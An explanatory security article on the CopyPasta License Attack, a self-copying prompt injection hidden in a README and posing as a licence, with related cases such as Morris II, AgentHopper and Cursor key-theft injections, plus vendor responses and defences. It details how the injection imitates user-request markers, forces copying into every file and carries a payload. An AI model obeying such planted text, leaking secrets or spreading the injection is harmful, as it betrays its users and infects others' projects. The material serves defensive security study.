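# The CopyPasta License Attack: a prompt injection that coding agents copy from project to project

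## What is the CopyPasta License Attack, and what came before it?

The CopyPasta License Attack is a piece of text that makes an AI coding agent copy it from one software project into another. Kenneth Yeung of the security company HiddenLayer published it on 4 September 2025 in *Prompts Gone Viral*. The text sits in a project's README, the file that introduces the project, and is disguised as a software licence that requires a copy in every file. An agent that accepts the terms writes the licence into whatever it works on next, and another agent that reads the result may do the same. The text can also carry harmful instructions. Yeung's sample only added a fairly harmless line of code to Python files, but an attacker could replace that line with a backdoor. HiddenLayer sells a product that detects such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

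### Instructions and data in one stream

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a software project, edits its files and can run commands. The project is usually kept in a repository, a folder that holds its files and their history, which developers often share on the website GitHub. When a user asks an agent to set up a project or fix a bug, the agent opens the files that look relevant. Their contents go into the model's context window, which is all the text the model receives as input for its next output. The context window also holds the toolmaker's standing instructions and the user's request, so a README written by a stranger can appear alongside them.

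A language model has no built-in way to separate instructions from data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains this by contrast with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can permanently prevent this by passing the form's contents to the database in a way that rules out treating them as a command. A language model offers no equivalent, because it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Toolmakers can reduce the risk by training a model to favour some instructions over others or by labelling untrusted text, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

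Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read while doing a task for someone else. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) demonstrated such attacks on real products, including Bing's chat service. Two and a half years before CopyPasta, they listed "worming", in which injected text spreads by itself, among the possible consequences.

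A README suits the trick especially well. Developers write READMEs in Markdown, a plain-text format that GitHub displays as a formatted web page. GitHub leaves Markdown comments off the page, but they stay in the raw file, which is what most agents read. A developer who inspects a project's GitHub page before downloading it won't see instructions hidden in a comment. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found a live example in a bug report filed in July 2026. The project's maintainers saw an ordinary complaint about a crash, but the report also contained a hidden comment telling their agent to leak an access token. Nakibly and Babo add that bug reports and READMEs expose different people. Anyone can file a bug report, and the project's own agents read it, whereas a README comes from the project's maintainers and visitors' agents read it.

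### The July attack on Cursor

HiddenLayer had used a hidden comment of this kind five weeks before CopyPasta. In *How Hidden Prompt Injections Can Hijack AI Code Assistants Like Cursor*, published on 31 July 2025, Schulz, Yeung and Bonner showed an attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The victim finds a project on GitHub, sees nothing odd, and asks Cursor to download it and help set it up. Cursor opens the README to find the setup steps. The hidden comment then makes it search the victim's files for secret keys to online services and send them to the attacker without asking permission.

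The victim had switched on Auto-Run, a mode in which Cursor runs commands without asking. The victim had also put the command that sent the keys on a list of forbidden commands, but a flaw in how Cursor checked the list let it run. Auto-Run is off by default, and Schulz and colleagues also demonstrated an attack that worked with it off. This second attack combined two tools that Cursor could use without permission, one for reading files and one for drawing diagrams. Neither looks dangerous alone, but together they let the attack steal the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other machines.

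The attack needed three ingredients, and Schulz and colleagues think others could reuse them against most agents:

- **Text that passes for the user's request.** Models learn in training to rank instructions, with the toolmaker's and the user's above anything in a document. A README should therefore carry little weight. The researchers got round this by wrapping their text in the markers that Cursor itself used to label what the user had typed.
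- **Tools that need no permission.** The researchers found these by taking the Cursor application apart and reading its code, though they note that an attacker can often just ask the model what tools it has.
- **A file the agent will naturally read.** For an agent that sets up projects, the README is the obvious choice.

Cursor's makers had patched the flaws by the time the post appeared. Even unpatched, the attack hit only one user or one machine at a time. To steal from more people, the attacker had to bring more people to the same README. Yeung gives this limit as the reason for developing CopyPasta, which was an attempt to remove it by making the victim's own projects spread the attack. CopyPasta kept the README, the hidden comment and the imitation of a user's request, and added an instruction to copy the injection.

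### Morris II: copying between email assistants

A self-copying prompt is an injected instruction that tells a model to reproduce the instruction in its output. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) had already built one that travelled between email assistants, which they describe in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. They called it Morris II, after the Morris Worm that spread across the early Internet in 1988.

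The email assistants in this attack use old mail to draft replies. When a message arrives, the software searches the user's stored emails for related ones and puts those in the model's context window. The attacker sends one email containing the self-copying prompt, and the software stores it. Later, a third person writes to the user, and the search retrieves the infected email. The model then writes a reply that contains both the prompt and private details from the user's other mail. The third person's software stores that reply, and the cycle can start again.

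Cohen and colleagues put the requirement in a formula. In slightly shortened notation, for a model G:

G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → p ‖ x

Here x is the self-copying prompt, w and y are the innocent text around it, and ‖ means that one piece of text follows another. The product of the payload is p, where the payload is the harmful action that the prompt asks for besides copying. Because x appears on both sides, the output of one model can serve as the attack on the next.

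Their first test used 50 real emails from one author's account. The researchers fed 25 incoming messages to Gemini Pro and ChatGPT 4.0, varying the number of old emails in the context window from 5 to 50. With Gemini they ran into a trade-off. When the window held 5 to 15 emails, Gemini copied the prompt and leaked data every time it met the infected email, but the search fetched that email for only 5–10% of incoming messages. With 35 or more, the search fetched it at least 65% of the time, and Gemini carried out the instructions in 30% of cases at best. The attacker did best in the middle, at 20 to 30 emails, where the worm would reach a new victim once in every two to five messages. (A separate variant hid the prompt in an image, which made the open model LLaVA class an advertisement as an email to forward instead of as spam.)

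In a revised version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale, with 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose mail is now a standard research dataset. In 3,000 runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash, they had the assistant answer messages, expand drafts, or write new emails from a subject line. With 20 emails in the context window, the whole sequence of fetching, copying and leaking succeeded about 20% of the time for the first two tasks, and less often for the third. That rate was partly due to how the infected email opened, which was with Wikipedia's introduction to Enron. In a comparison where the search returned 70% of the mailbox, the email was fetched 77.1% of the time with this opening, against 19.5% for one that opened with polite greetings.

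The researchers also sent the prompt down a chain of 20 mailboxes. Copying and leaking together succeeded more than 90% of the time as far as the eleventh mailbox, then declined to between about 40% and 80% by the twentieth, depending on how many emails the model was given. These rates are impressive because only an exact copy counted. However, the researchers placed the infected email in the context window at every step, so the test measures how well the text survives repeated copying and gives little indication of how fast it would spread. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) summarises a still later version, renamed RAGworm, in which each infected assistant compromises 20 new ones within the first one to three days.

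The researchers ran the first two versions of the test in a laboratory, on an email program they had built themselves, and deliberately kept the worm away from real products. Yeung argues that it would have had limited effect on those products, because people usually check what an email assistant has written before it is sent, and the assistant can do little harm beyond leaking data. Cohen and colleagues concede that a person who reads the drafts can stop the worm, but they reply that users should not have to make up for a system's weaknesses, and that nobody checks the drafts of a fully automatic assistant.

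Yeung's point about harm seems stronger than his point about checking, because somebody will probably run the code that a coding agent produces, while an email assistant produces email. The point about checking is less clear, since Yeung himself recommends human approval (a setting in which the agent must ask the user before it changes a file or runs a command) as a way of catching CopyPasta. Still, people may check a coding agent's work less often. Many coding agents write files in the project folder without asking for confirmation, according to heise online's *39C3*, a report on a talk by the security researcher Johann Rehberger at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress.

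### AgentHopper: copying between repositories

Rehberger had built the closest relative of CopyPasta himself. Throughout August 2025 he published flaws in AI tools on his blog, Embrace The Red, and the series ended with Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper*, a working demonstration of what he called an AI virus. It moved through Git repositories (Git is the software that tracks a project's history and exchanges changes with GitHub) in these steps:

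1. A developer's agent reads an injected prompt, which makes it download and run a program, also called AgentHopper.
2. The program looks for other repositories on the developer's machine and inserts the prompt at the start of a file in each.
3. It uploads the altered repositories to GitHub.
4. Another developer downloads one of them and sets an agent to work on it, and that agent meets the prompt.

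The second developer may well use a different agent, so Rehberger wrote one prompt with separate instructions for GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro. In all but Amazon Q, the prompt got the agent to give itself more power by editing its own configuration. In Amazon Q, it abused a command the agent could already run. The vendors had patched all four flaws before he published. As a precaution, his program asked for his approval before touching each repository. He had an AI model help write it and found it worryingly easy to make.

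Yeung credits Embrace The Red only with "theoreticals", which undersells AgentHopper if that is what he had in mind. AgentHopper does differ from CopyPasta in what does the copying. In AgentHopper, the model only starts the download. An ordinary program then searches, inserts and uploads, much as conventional malware would. This makes the copies exact and the spread fast, but the attacker first needs a flaw that lets the agent run a program the attacker chose. Fixing that flaw stops the copying, at least for users who have not chosen to give their agents the same powers.

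CopyPasta relies on the model itself, rather than such a program, to reproduce the text while writing the files the user asked for. When Yeung had Cursor create a new project from an infected template, the new project's own README contained the hidden comment. Writing a README is normal for a coding agent. The drawback for the attacker is that the version of CopyPasta Yeung showed never uploads anything.

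### Why a virus and not a worm

That last limitation explains why CopyPasta is called a virus. *Malware*, a chapter in the textbook for Berkeley's computer security course CS 161, distinguishes a virus from a worm by its need for some user action to spread. The *virus* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, emphasizes that a virus attaches itself to other programs or files and hides there until something activates it. CopyPasta fits both descriptions. It sits in a README until a user points an agent at the project and asks it to do some work. The agent then copies it into a new project, where it stays until the user shares that project and someone else's agent reads it. Yeung does not argue for the word "virus", but he describes the spread as semi-autonomous and compares it to that of early computer viruses.

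Sources classify these programs differently. Rehberger also calls AgentHopper a "virus", and Embrace The Red compares it to the infections that once spread between Commodore Amiga computers on floppy disks. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of attacks that begin with prompt injection, classifies it as an AI worm. Both labels are defensible, since AgentHopper uploads itself unaided but then spreads only if a developer downloads the result. Morris II counts as a worm when the assistant answers mail automatically, but it looks more like a virus if the user has to press "send" on every draft.

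The classification matters in practice because CopyPasta needs a person's help for each hop, meaning each complete passage from an infected project to a new one. Somebody has to start a project from an infected one, or bring its files into their own work, and use an agent that follows the instructions in the licence. The classic worms could make the equivalent jump between machines with nobody at the keyboard.

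## How does the hidden text get itself copied, and which tools copied it?

Yeung's demonstration starts with a template for MCP (the Model Context Protocol), a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools and data. A template is a skeleton project, and it suits the attack because developers copy its contents to start their own projects.

### One hop, from template to new project

Yeung put the CopyPasta text in a hidden comment in the template's README. When a developer asks Cursor to create a project from the template, Cursor reads the raw file, including the comment.

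Cursor now writes the new project, including a line of code that the developer never asked for. It also writes a README that contains the original injection, again in a hidden comment. Another person's agent may later read this README and repeat the process, though Yeung describes this second round without showing it.

After one hop, the infected README belongs to a developer who doesn't know it contains an attack and whose good reputation helps the attacker. Nakibly and Babo reason that an attack in a README requires a maintainer who is willing to attack the users of their own project, but that holds only for the first template.

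The fake licence contains an instruction to put a copy of it in every file the agent creates or edits, not just READMEs. In a Markdown file, the copy is hidden when the page is rendered. In a Python file, it is an ordinary comment that anyone who opens the file can see, but it looks like a licence notice, and programmers routinely scroll past those.

Copies in source files give later agents more chances to read the text. *Takedown* (2025), a study of weaknesses in coding agents, found that three of the agents it examined add the file the user is viewing to the model's prompt without asking for further approval. A developer using one of those three could expose the model to CopyPasta by having an infected file open while asking for something else. The other agents in the study load files through a reading tool that needs the user's approval, but this offers little protection here because few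 people would refuse an agent permission to read a README.

### What the hidden text contains

The text is short, and it has five working parts:

- a frame that imitates a request from the user and presents the rest as setup instructions
- a claim that a licence protects the project and that anyone building on it must comply
- a rule that the agent must copy the full text into every file it creates or edits, as a comment in whatever style suits that file
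- an instruction not to refer back to the README in place of a full copy
- a payload, which in this case is one line of code at the start of every Python file

The frame does the same job as in HiddenLayer's July attack on Cursor, making a stranger's text pass for something the user typed.

Programming languages mark comments differently, so the rule about comment styles lets the agent add the whole text to a source file without breaking the code, since comments have no effect when the program runs. Someone writing an ordinary computer virus would need to work out the right format for each kind of file. Here the attacker can leave that to the model, which already knows the formats. Yeung's wording is rather loose, with two different accounts of where in a file the copy belongs, but Cursor reproduced the text anyway.

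The ban on referring back to the README prevents an obvious shortcut. Programmers usually apply a long licence to many files by writing a line or two in each that points to the full text. If the agent did this, the new project would contain a reference to the attack but not the attack itself, so the attack would stop spreading.

The payload is separate from the copying. Yeung's line contacts HiddenLayer's website and prints the status code it returns, which is about the mildest payload that could still show that an outsider chose what went into the code. Cursor only writes the line. The request is sent when someone runs the Python file, and that person may never have used Cursor or seen the template. Yeung lists more harmful payloads an attacker could use instead, including code that steals data, wastes computing resources or tampers with critical files, but he did not demonstrate any of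 them with CopyPasta.

### Why a licence?

Yeung attributes part of the attack's success to the high priority coding agents give to licensing. He says they do this because the toolmaker's standing instructions cast the model as a coding assistant, and that this makes the model "extremely eager to proliferate the viral license agreement". He jokingly thanks the GNU General Public License (GPL) for this. People have long called the GPL viral because it lets anyone alter and redistribute a program but requires altered versions to carry the same terms.

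Real licences do require programmers to copy certain text along with code. The MIT licence, one of the most widely used, permits almost anything as long as its copyright and permission notices appear in "all copies or substantial portions" of the software, according to *MIT License* in SPDX, a standard catalogue of licences. A developer who builds on an MIT-licensed template may well have to keep those notices. The GPL comes with advice, reprinted in Debian's *How to Apply These Terms to Your New Programs*, to attach notices to the start of each source file. GNU's own guide to applying its licences also includes a step for adding notices to each file. An agent that copies a licence notice from a template into a new project may therefore be doing what a conscientious programmer would do.

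CopyPasta differs from these models in two ways. The GPL advises including at least a copyright line and a pointer to the full notice in each file, but CopyPasta forbids the pointer and requires the full text. CopyPasta also requires a program to begin by contacting a particular website, which neither the MIT licence nor the GPL does. A human programmer who read the terms would probably balk at this requirement.

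Yeung's explanation is plausible, but it is his interpretation, and he reports no test of it. To learn how much the licence claim affects whether agents obey, someone would need to give the same agents two versions of the text, one with the claim and one with the same copying rule presented as something else, and count how often they obeyed each.

The licence may matter less than Yeung suggests. HiddenLayer's July injection contained no self-copying licence, and Cursor still followed it, so a convincing imitation of a user's request may be enough. But Yeung reports that three other tools also copied CopyPasta. Text that imitates Cursor's own markers shouldn't work equally well on all of them unless they label user requests in a similar way or Yeung adapted the text for each, and he doesn't say whether he did. Perhaps those tools copied the text because of the licence, or perhaps their models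 would have followed any confident setup instructions in a README.

Standing instructions on licences also vary from tool to tool. Tech Dev Notes, a website that tracks software releases, has a copy of the instructions for GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. One of them reads: "NEVER add copyright or license headers unless specifically requested." Under the same instructions, the agent should keep its changes minimal and focused on the task, and should not add inline comments unless the user wants them. An agent that followed all of these instructions would be unlikely to copy CopyPasta's hidden text.

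OpenAI presumably included the line in that prompt because its models had a habit of adding licence headers unasked, which would fit Yeung's account. But the line also shows that a toolmaker can tell an agent not to add them, and that Yeung was describing a tendency of certain tools rather than a fixed feature of coding agents. Yeung doesn't mention Codex, and the instruction alone doesn't establish how Codex would respond to CopyPasta, because it allows headers that the user requests and CopyPasta imitates a user's request.

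### Which tools copied it, and what their users could see

Yeung shows output only from Cursor. He adds that Windsurf, Kiro and Aider "copy the attack to new files seamlessly", but gives no screenshots or further detail. Windsurf and Kiro are code editors with built-in agents, like Cursor, and Aider is an agent that developers run from the command line. He does not say whether each tool also added the payload, or whether each produced an infected README in a separate project, as Cursor did.

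The list suggests that the problem goes beyond a bug in Cursor. The tools come from different makers, and the attack only requires each of them to read a file and write some others, which is their normal work. AgentHopper, by contrast, needed a separate set of instructions for each tool it attacked.

Yeung notes that users may be able to see the copied comment, the payload or both, depending on whether the agent has a graphical or command-line interface. He considers the attack "far less effective" when users can see this text, because they can react. He does not say which of the four tools show the text, or which type of interface shows more of it.

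The difference might come from how the tools display changes. A command-line agent may print its proposed changes in the terminal as plain text, where a Markdown comment is as visible as anything else. A graphical editor may show a list of changed files for the user to open, or a preview of the README that leaves out the comment. But many editors also display changes line by line, so a graphical interface doesn't always hide the comment. *Takedown* recorded whether the user could notice the injected text for each agent and route of attack, for example because a dialog displayed it, and this also varied between agents.

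Someone approving a long list of changes may also see the text, but carry on without recognising it as an attack because it is headed as a licence. The payload is easier to spot, at least in Yeung's version, because there is no obvious reason for a line that contacts an unfamiliar website to be at the top of every Python file.

The number of changes can also reveal the attack. Yeung calls such attacks "relatively noisy" because they often modify several files at once. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix one bug and expects one file to change. If the agent also adds the same long comment to other files, the list of changed files will look wrong before the developer has read the changes themselves. Each copy is another place where a person might notice the text.

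This warning sign is probably weaker in the situation Yeung demonstrated. When an agent creates a project from a template, every file is new, so the developer expects a lot of unfamiliar code and has no earlier version to compare it with. The number of changes would not by itself raise suspicion, though an identical comment in every file would still look odd to someone who read them.

### The limits of the published evidence

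Yeung's post shows that Cursor, at least once, copied the hidden text from a template's README into a new project's README and added the chosen line to the code. This proves the attack is possible. The post includes screenshots of the result but no success rate or number of trials, so we don't know how reliable the attack is.

The post does not name the models or give the tools' versions, either. This is a serious gap, because an agent combines a model with the software around it, and Cursor lets users choose between models from several companies. One model might copy the text every time while another ignores it. Anyone who failed to repeat the demonstration could not tell whether the original result was fragile or whether they had used a different model. Yeung also does not say whether Cursor needed approval before it wrote the files, which would help readers judge how useful a human check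 was.

HiddenLayer's researchers also wrote the infected README and asked Cursor for a project based on that template, so Cursor had good reason to read the file and create new ones. Such requests are common, but the demonstration doesn't show what happens when an agent encounters the text in a large project while working on something unrelated.

The most important limitation for a claim about viruses is that the post shows only one hop. Yeung writes of "a chain reaction of infections across development environments", which would require the second agent to obey the copy as readily as the first obeyed the original. This is reasonable to expect because the second README contains the original injection, but it is still an extrapolation. Small changes could build up over several rounds of copying, and each new agent may use a different model. *CARI* (2026) later followed a different attack through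 five hops between fresh coding agents, so longer chains are possible in principle, but we can't use that result to fill in the missing figures for CopyPasta.

Some press coverage claimed more than HiddenLayer's post did. cryptonewz's *Coinbase’s Go-To AI Coding Tool Found Vulnerable to ‘CopyPasta’ Exploit* (2025), a copy of a report by the news site CoinDesk, says that HiddenLayer had demonstrated backdoors, but Yeung had only named them as a possible adaptation. The headline mentions Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, because its engineers used Cursor. The post does not mention Coinbase or give any evidence that CopyPasta reached the company's code.

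The same report wrongly places the hidden instructions in files such as LICENSE.txt. In the demonstration, they were in a README, disguised as a licence. A Markdown comment would be visible in LICENSE.txt, because GitHub displays plain text files without rendering Markdown. An infected agent could in theory put a copy there later, since the rule covers every file it creates or edits, but a developer who checked only the licence file would miss the README where Yeung's attack began.

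## What did the toolmakers do, and which defences reach this attack?

Neither Cursor nor Coinbase is known to have replied publicly to CopyPasta. CoinDesk had asked Coinbase for comment, according to a copy of CoinDesk's report on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Yeung quotes no statement from the makers of any of the four tools and does not say whether HiddenLayer warned them before he published. He also gives no CVE number, the public identifier that a known software flaw usually receives.

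HiddenLayer normally publishes such details, and it was corresponding with Cursor about a different flaw both before and after the CopyPasta post appeared. One possible reason for their absence here is that a CVE suits a mistake that a toolmaker can correct in the next version, while CopyPasta relies on agents doing their normal work.

### Responses to HiddenLayer's related reports

Cursor dealt with the July flaws quickly. It released patches in version 1.3, and Schulz and colleagues thanked the company for its fast responses.

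The next flaw took longer to fix. Cursor lets users keep an allowlist of commands that the agent may run without asking. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) showed that an attacker could nest a command that was not on the list inside one that was, and Cursor would run both. HiddenLayer reported the flaw, now CVE-2025-62354, on 29 July 2025. Cursor said a fix would take time, was still working on it in late September, and confirmed it on 5 November. In a statement for the advisory, Cursor called the allowlist "best-effort, not a security boundary" and said prompt injection might bypass it. It recommended its sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, which was then available only on macOS.

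Windsurf's makers did not respond, according to HiddenLayer's *Data Exfiltration from Tool-Assisted Setup* (2025). As in the July attack on Cursor, a hidden comment in a README made the agent leak keys, this time even with automatic execution switched off. HiddenLayer reported the attack on 1 August, followed up two weeks later, still had no response on 18 September, and published on 17 October.

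On the same day, the company published a second Windsurf flaw, which is closer to CopyPasta because it involved writing to files. HiddenLayer's *Path Traversal in File Tools Allowing Arbitrary Filesystem Access* (2025) describes how a hidden comment got the agent to read and overwrite a file outside the project. This worked even with the file-writing tool on Windsurf's deny list, so users who relied on that list to block writing may have had less protection than they thought.

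AWS, the Amazon business that makes Kiro, responded in a bulletin of 7 October, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025). It thanked HiddenLayer, Embrace The Red and another researcher, but did not specify what HiddenLayer had contributed. After the fixes, Amazon Q Developer needed human approval before running several commands that attackers could abuse. Kiro needed approval before changing certain settings files, but only if the user had chosen its Supervised mode.

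Rehberger had advised AWS more broadly that Kiro should not write files to disk without the developer's approval, a recommendation he lists in Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*. Developers would then have had to approve CopyPasta's file changes too. AWS fixed the specific flaw within three weeks but did not change ordinary file-writing.

In December 2025, The Hacker News reported on IDEsaster, a survey in which the researcher Ari Marzouk found more than 30 flaws, 24 with CVE numbers, in AI coding tools including Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro. Every tool he tested was vulnerable. Some of his attacks depended, as CopyPasta does, on agents being able to edit project files without asking.

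### Why the patches miss CopyPasta

The fixes from Cursor and AWS restrict which commands an agent can run, which settings it can change and where it can send data. CopyPasta can spread without any of these actions, because the agent only has to write project files.

Both companies still allow this by default. According to *Agent Security*, part of Cursor's 2026 documentation, the agent can modify files in the open project without approval, except for configuration files, and the changes are saved to disk immediately. An earlier version of the page described the same default. But Schulz and colleagues, who read the application's code in July 2025, listed file editing among the tools that required permission. Cursor may have saved each change first and then asked the user whether to keep it.

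(Cursor is now called Grok Build. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that it has kept its agent harness, the software around the model, so documentation under the old name probably still describes it.)

By default, Kiro runs in Autopilot mode, which applies changes without a review step. Kiro's *Privacy and security*, updated in August 2026, lists protected files that need approval in both Autopilot and Supervised mode, a stricter rule than the 2025 fix. The list covers settings and Git's internal files, so an agent can still write a README, a licence or a Python file without triggering this approval requirement.

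In 2026 the security company Mindgard accused Cursor of leaving a different flaw unpatched for seven months. The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility* reports that Cursor replied that "customers decide which repositories" and other material to bring in, and that problems caused by malicious inputs generally fall outside its bug bounty, which pays for reports of flaws. A poisoned README would presumably count as a malicious input.

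This position is reasonable for a stranger's template, and Cursor advises people to open untrusted repositories in a basic text editor. It works less well once the injection has been copied into another project, when the infected README may belong to a colleague and nobody has a reason to distrust it.

### Cleaning or scanning files before the agent reads them

The earliest place to stop a hop is before the text enters the context window. Software could delete Markdown comments from a README first, so that the agent receives roughly what a visitor to the GitHub page sees. This would have stopped Yeung's demonstration at the start, and the agent would lose little, since setup instructions rarely depend on hidden comments. However, an agent asked to revise a README might delete the maintainers' own comments when it saves the cleaned version.

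The method wouldn't work for the copies in source files. Comments there are visible and often explain things the agent needs to know, so deleting them all would make the agent worse at its job. Attackers also don't have to hide their text. Schulz and colleagues left the injection visible in their second Cursor attack, and the agent still followed it.

Scanning checks a file for signs of an attack without changing it. Yeung recommends it for all untrusted data that enters a model's context window, because people can't inspect that much text by hand. Schulz and colleagues demonstrated HiddenLayer's own detector inside Cursor, where it let a harmless repository through and blocked a malicious one. Their demonstration predates CopyPasta, and they reported no error rates.

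CopyPasta is hard for a scanner to detect because genuine licences also contain instructions to copy them. A strict scanner would raise false alarms over ordinary legal text, while one that searched for fixed phrases would miss a reworded attack. A language model could assess the text more flexibly, but the text might influence its judgement.

Cursor's users can build a scanner with hooks, which are small programs that Cursor runs at set points in the agent's work. Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* suggests a hook that redacts or blocks sensitive files before the agent reads them. In the worked example, though, the hook blocks the whole file when it finds a secret key. Blocking an infected README in this way would stop the attack, but the agent would also lose the setup instructions it was looking for.

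A hook that runs after the agent has generated code, but before Cursor saves it, looks more promising. Cursor suggests using this kind of hook to check for security vulnerabilities and for licensed code that might cause legal trouble. CopyPasta is disguised as licence text, so a check for unrequested licence text could catch it even if nobody had thought about prompt injection when writing the check. A program can also easily detect the same long comment in many files. The hook would still need a list of licences the team uses, or it would block those too.

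### Making the model less likely to obey

Some defences let the model read the text but try to stop it from following the instructions in it. Cursor's users can write rules, which are standing instructions added to every request. A rule could forbid new licence notices, as the instructions for OpenAI's Codex CLI do. Such a rule is very easy to add, but Cursor warns that rules are "suggestions, not guarantees", and the model might follow CopyPasta's imitation of a user's request over a general rule.

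Toolmakers could counter that imitation by removing their own user-request markers from any file the agent reads. Schulz and colleagues note that most systems don't do this. It seems worth doing but may not be enough. The marker in CopyPasta's published text differs from the one in the July attack on Cursor and matches the one HiddenLayer used in its report on Windsurf's key leak. Unless Cursor had changed its marker by September, its agent obeyed an inexact imitation, which a filter for exact matches would have missed.

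### Reviewing the changes

Yeung recommends human approval, which lets a person reject files after the agent has written them. This is probably the most direct defence against CopyPasta, because the attack cannot spread without leaving its text in a file.

In Supervised mode, Kiro pauses after each turn in which the agent edits files and shows the user a diff, a list of the lines added and removed. Hidden Markdown comments appear in the diff as ordinary text. The user can reject one group of lines and keep the rest, so they can remove a fake licence from an existing file without losing the bug fix beside it. The diff helps less in a new project, where every line is new. In Kiro's *Autopilot*, AWS recommends Supervised mode for unfamiliar code, but the user has to switch it on.

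Review can also come too late. Kiro writes the changes to disk during the agent's turn, even in Supervised mode, and restores the old files if the user rejects them. Cursor also saves changes immediately, and warns that auto-reload, which restarts a program whenever its files change, might run them before anyone has reviewed them. With CopyPasta, the added line could contact the attacker's website while the developer was still reading the diff. Rejecting the changes would stop the copy from spreading but couldn't undo what the payload had already done.

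The main drawback of approval prompts is the time they take. Cursor can ask for approval of every action, but the company says this "significantly slows down the development experience" and that most teams use hooks instead. Someone who has to approve dozens of routine edits may also stop reading them closely. Approval prompts have also had flaws. AWS disclosed one in *CVE-2026-9255* (2026) that let Kiro's command-line tool run commands without the user's approval.

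### Sandboxes and branch protection

A sandbox does little to stop the copying, because an agent that creates a project must be able to write to that project's folder, and that write access is all CopyPasta needs. The infected README then leaves the sandbox as part of the finished work.

Sandboxing is more useful against the payload. Cursor's agents run on the user's own machine by default, with the user's access to files and networks, and Cursor suggests a separate virtual machine for people who need stronger isolation. If the agent tests its Python program there, a malicious line can reach only what the virtual machine can reach. The developer loses this protection when running the same program on an ordinary laptop. A sandbox that blocked all network access would prevent the agent from downloading the software libraries that many projects need.

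Branch protection acts later still, when the developer shares the work. This GitHub setting can require another person to approve changes before they enter a project's main version, which gives that reviewer a chance to notice the licence comments. If the reviewer rejects the changes, the infected files won't reach people who download the main version, but they will still be on the first developer's machine, where an agent could read them again.

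The setting takes up a second person's time, and it doesn't protect a new repository until somebody turns it on. That matters for CopyPasta because Yeung's demonstration ends with a new project. A reviewer who asks a coding agent to check the changes puts the injection into another context window.

Blocking the agent from uploading code is no substitute, because in this attack the developer uploads the code. Cursor gives such a block as an example of what a hook can do.

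## Has self-copying text spread through real repositories, and do current models obey it?

The best evidence on real repositories is Nakibly and Babo's 2026 search of GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found a few dozen attacks, none of them self-copying. Laboratory work from the same year shows that models can still be made to copy injected text, though results vary widely between models.

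### The search of GitHub

Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue (a bug report or request) and pull request (a proposed change to a project) created between June and September 2026. They used an archive of GitHub activity to add comments and more issues and pull requests dating back to August 2025, just before HiddenLayer published CopyPasta. The total was 142.7 million items. They also downloaded the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity).

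The search looked for concealment instead of suspicious wording. In an earlier trial on one month of GitHub text, a list of 3,721 typical attack phrases produced 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms. Many of these came from people discussing prompt injection or testing defences against it.

About 4.9 million issues, pull requests and comments contained hidden text. Two language models narrowed these down to 13,141 that seemed to address an agent. More than half were text from the projects' own templates, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. The researchers read the remaining 5,251 one by one and kept 2,281.

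Only 43 of these were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen tried to steal secrets such as access tokens, 16 tried to get the agent to do something that benefited the attacker, and eight tried to forge the agent's verdict, for example by telling it to pass a security check. Two thirds of the 2,281 were notes projects left for their own agents.

READMEs contained fewer attacks, but at a higher rate. Four of the two million repositories (one in 500,000) had an attack in their README. There were only two different attacks, each found in a project and in a renamed copy of it. One told language models to buy BETA tokens. The other told coding agents to download, launch and train a model without asking the user for confirmation.

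Nakibly and Babo's results are fairly strong evidence that CopyPasta has not spread widely among popular projects. Their count included every repository that carried a copy of the same text, so a spreading README would have shown up as one attack in many repositories.

But a project infected by CopyPasta would usually be new and obscure, since Yeung's demonstration ends with an agent creating one. Nakibly and Babo included such projects when they scanned the READMEs of 250,000 repositories created in one week of October 2026, with no minimum number of stars. They found no attacks. If the sample was representative and the scan missed nothing, the true rate was probably below about 12 per million new repositories (the usual 95% upper limit when a search finds nothing), so a small outbreak is still possible.

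The search covered only hidden text in public places, not code files, where CopyPasta also copies itself as an ordinary, visible comment. When an agent builds a whole project from an infected template, it will probably write a README that the search could find. When it edits a few Python files in an existing project, it may leave copies only in the code, which the search would have missed. The researchers also couldn't recover anything their models had wrongly filtered out, and text disguised as a licence might be easy to filter out by mistake.

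### The closest real parallel

One of the texts they found has a rule very similar to CopyPasta's. Hidden text in a pull request for a project called screenpipe tells AI agents to add the project's promotional header to every source file they create or edit, "even outside screenpipe repo". An agent that obeyed would add the header to its user's other projects.

Nakibly and Babo class this as growth hacking rather than an attack. They describe the header as promotional but don't say whether the header itself contains the instruction to add it. If it doesn't, an agent that obeyed would add the advertisement to other projects, but agents working on those projects would have no instruction to spread it further. They don't report whether any agent obeyed.

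The researchers saw a real agent obey a milder request. The project Fleet's pull request template contains a hidden request for agents to state which tool and model they are, and the agent did so in the pull request the researchers examined. This is a single case, and the request was reasonable, but CopyPasta depends on looking like this kind of project rule.

Such rules are becoming more common. Between June and September 2026, projects' hidden notes to their own agents rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests. Attacks showed no clear trend. Nakibly and Babo worry that the projects' notes are building the trust in hidden text that attackers need. I think they have a point, because a toolmaker can't simply train agents to ignore hidden comments if projects rely on them.

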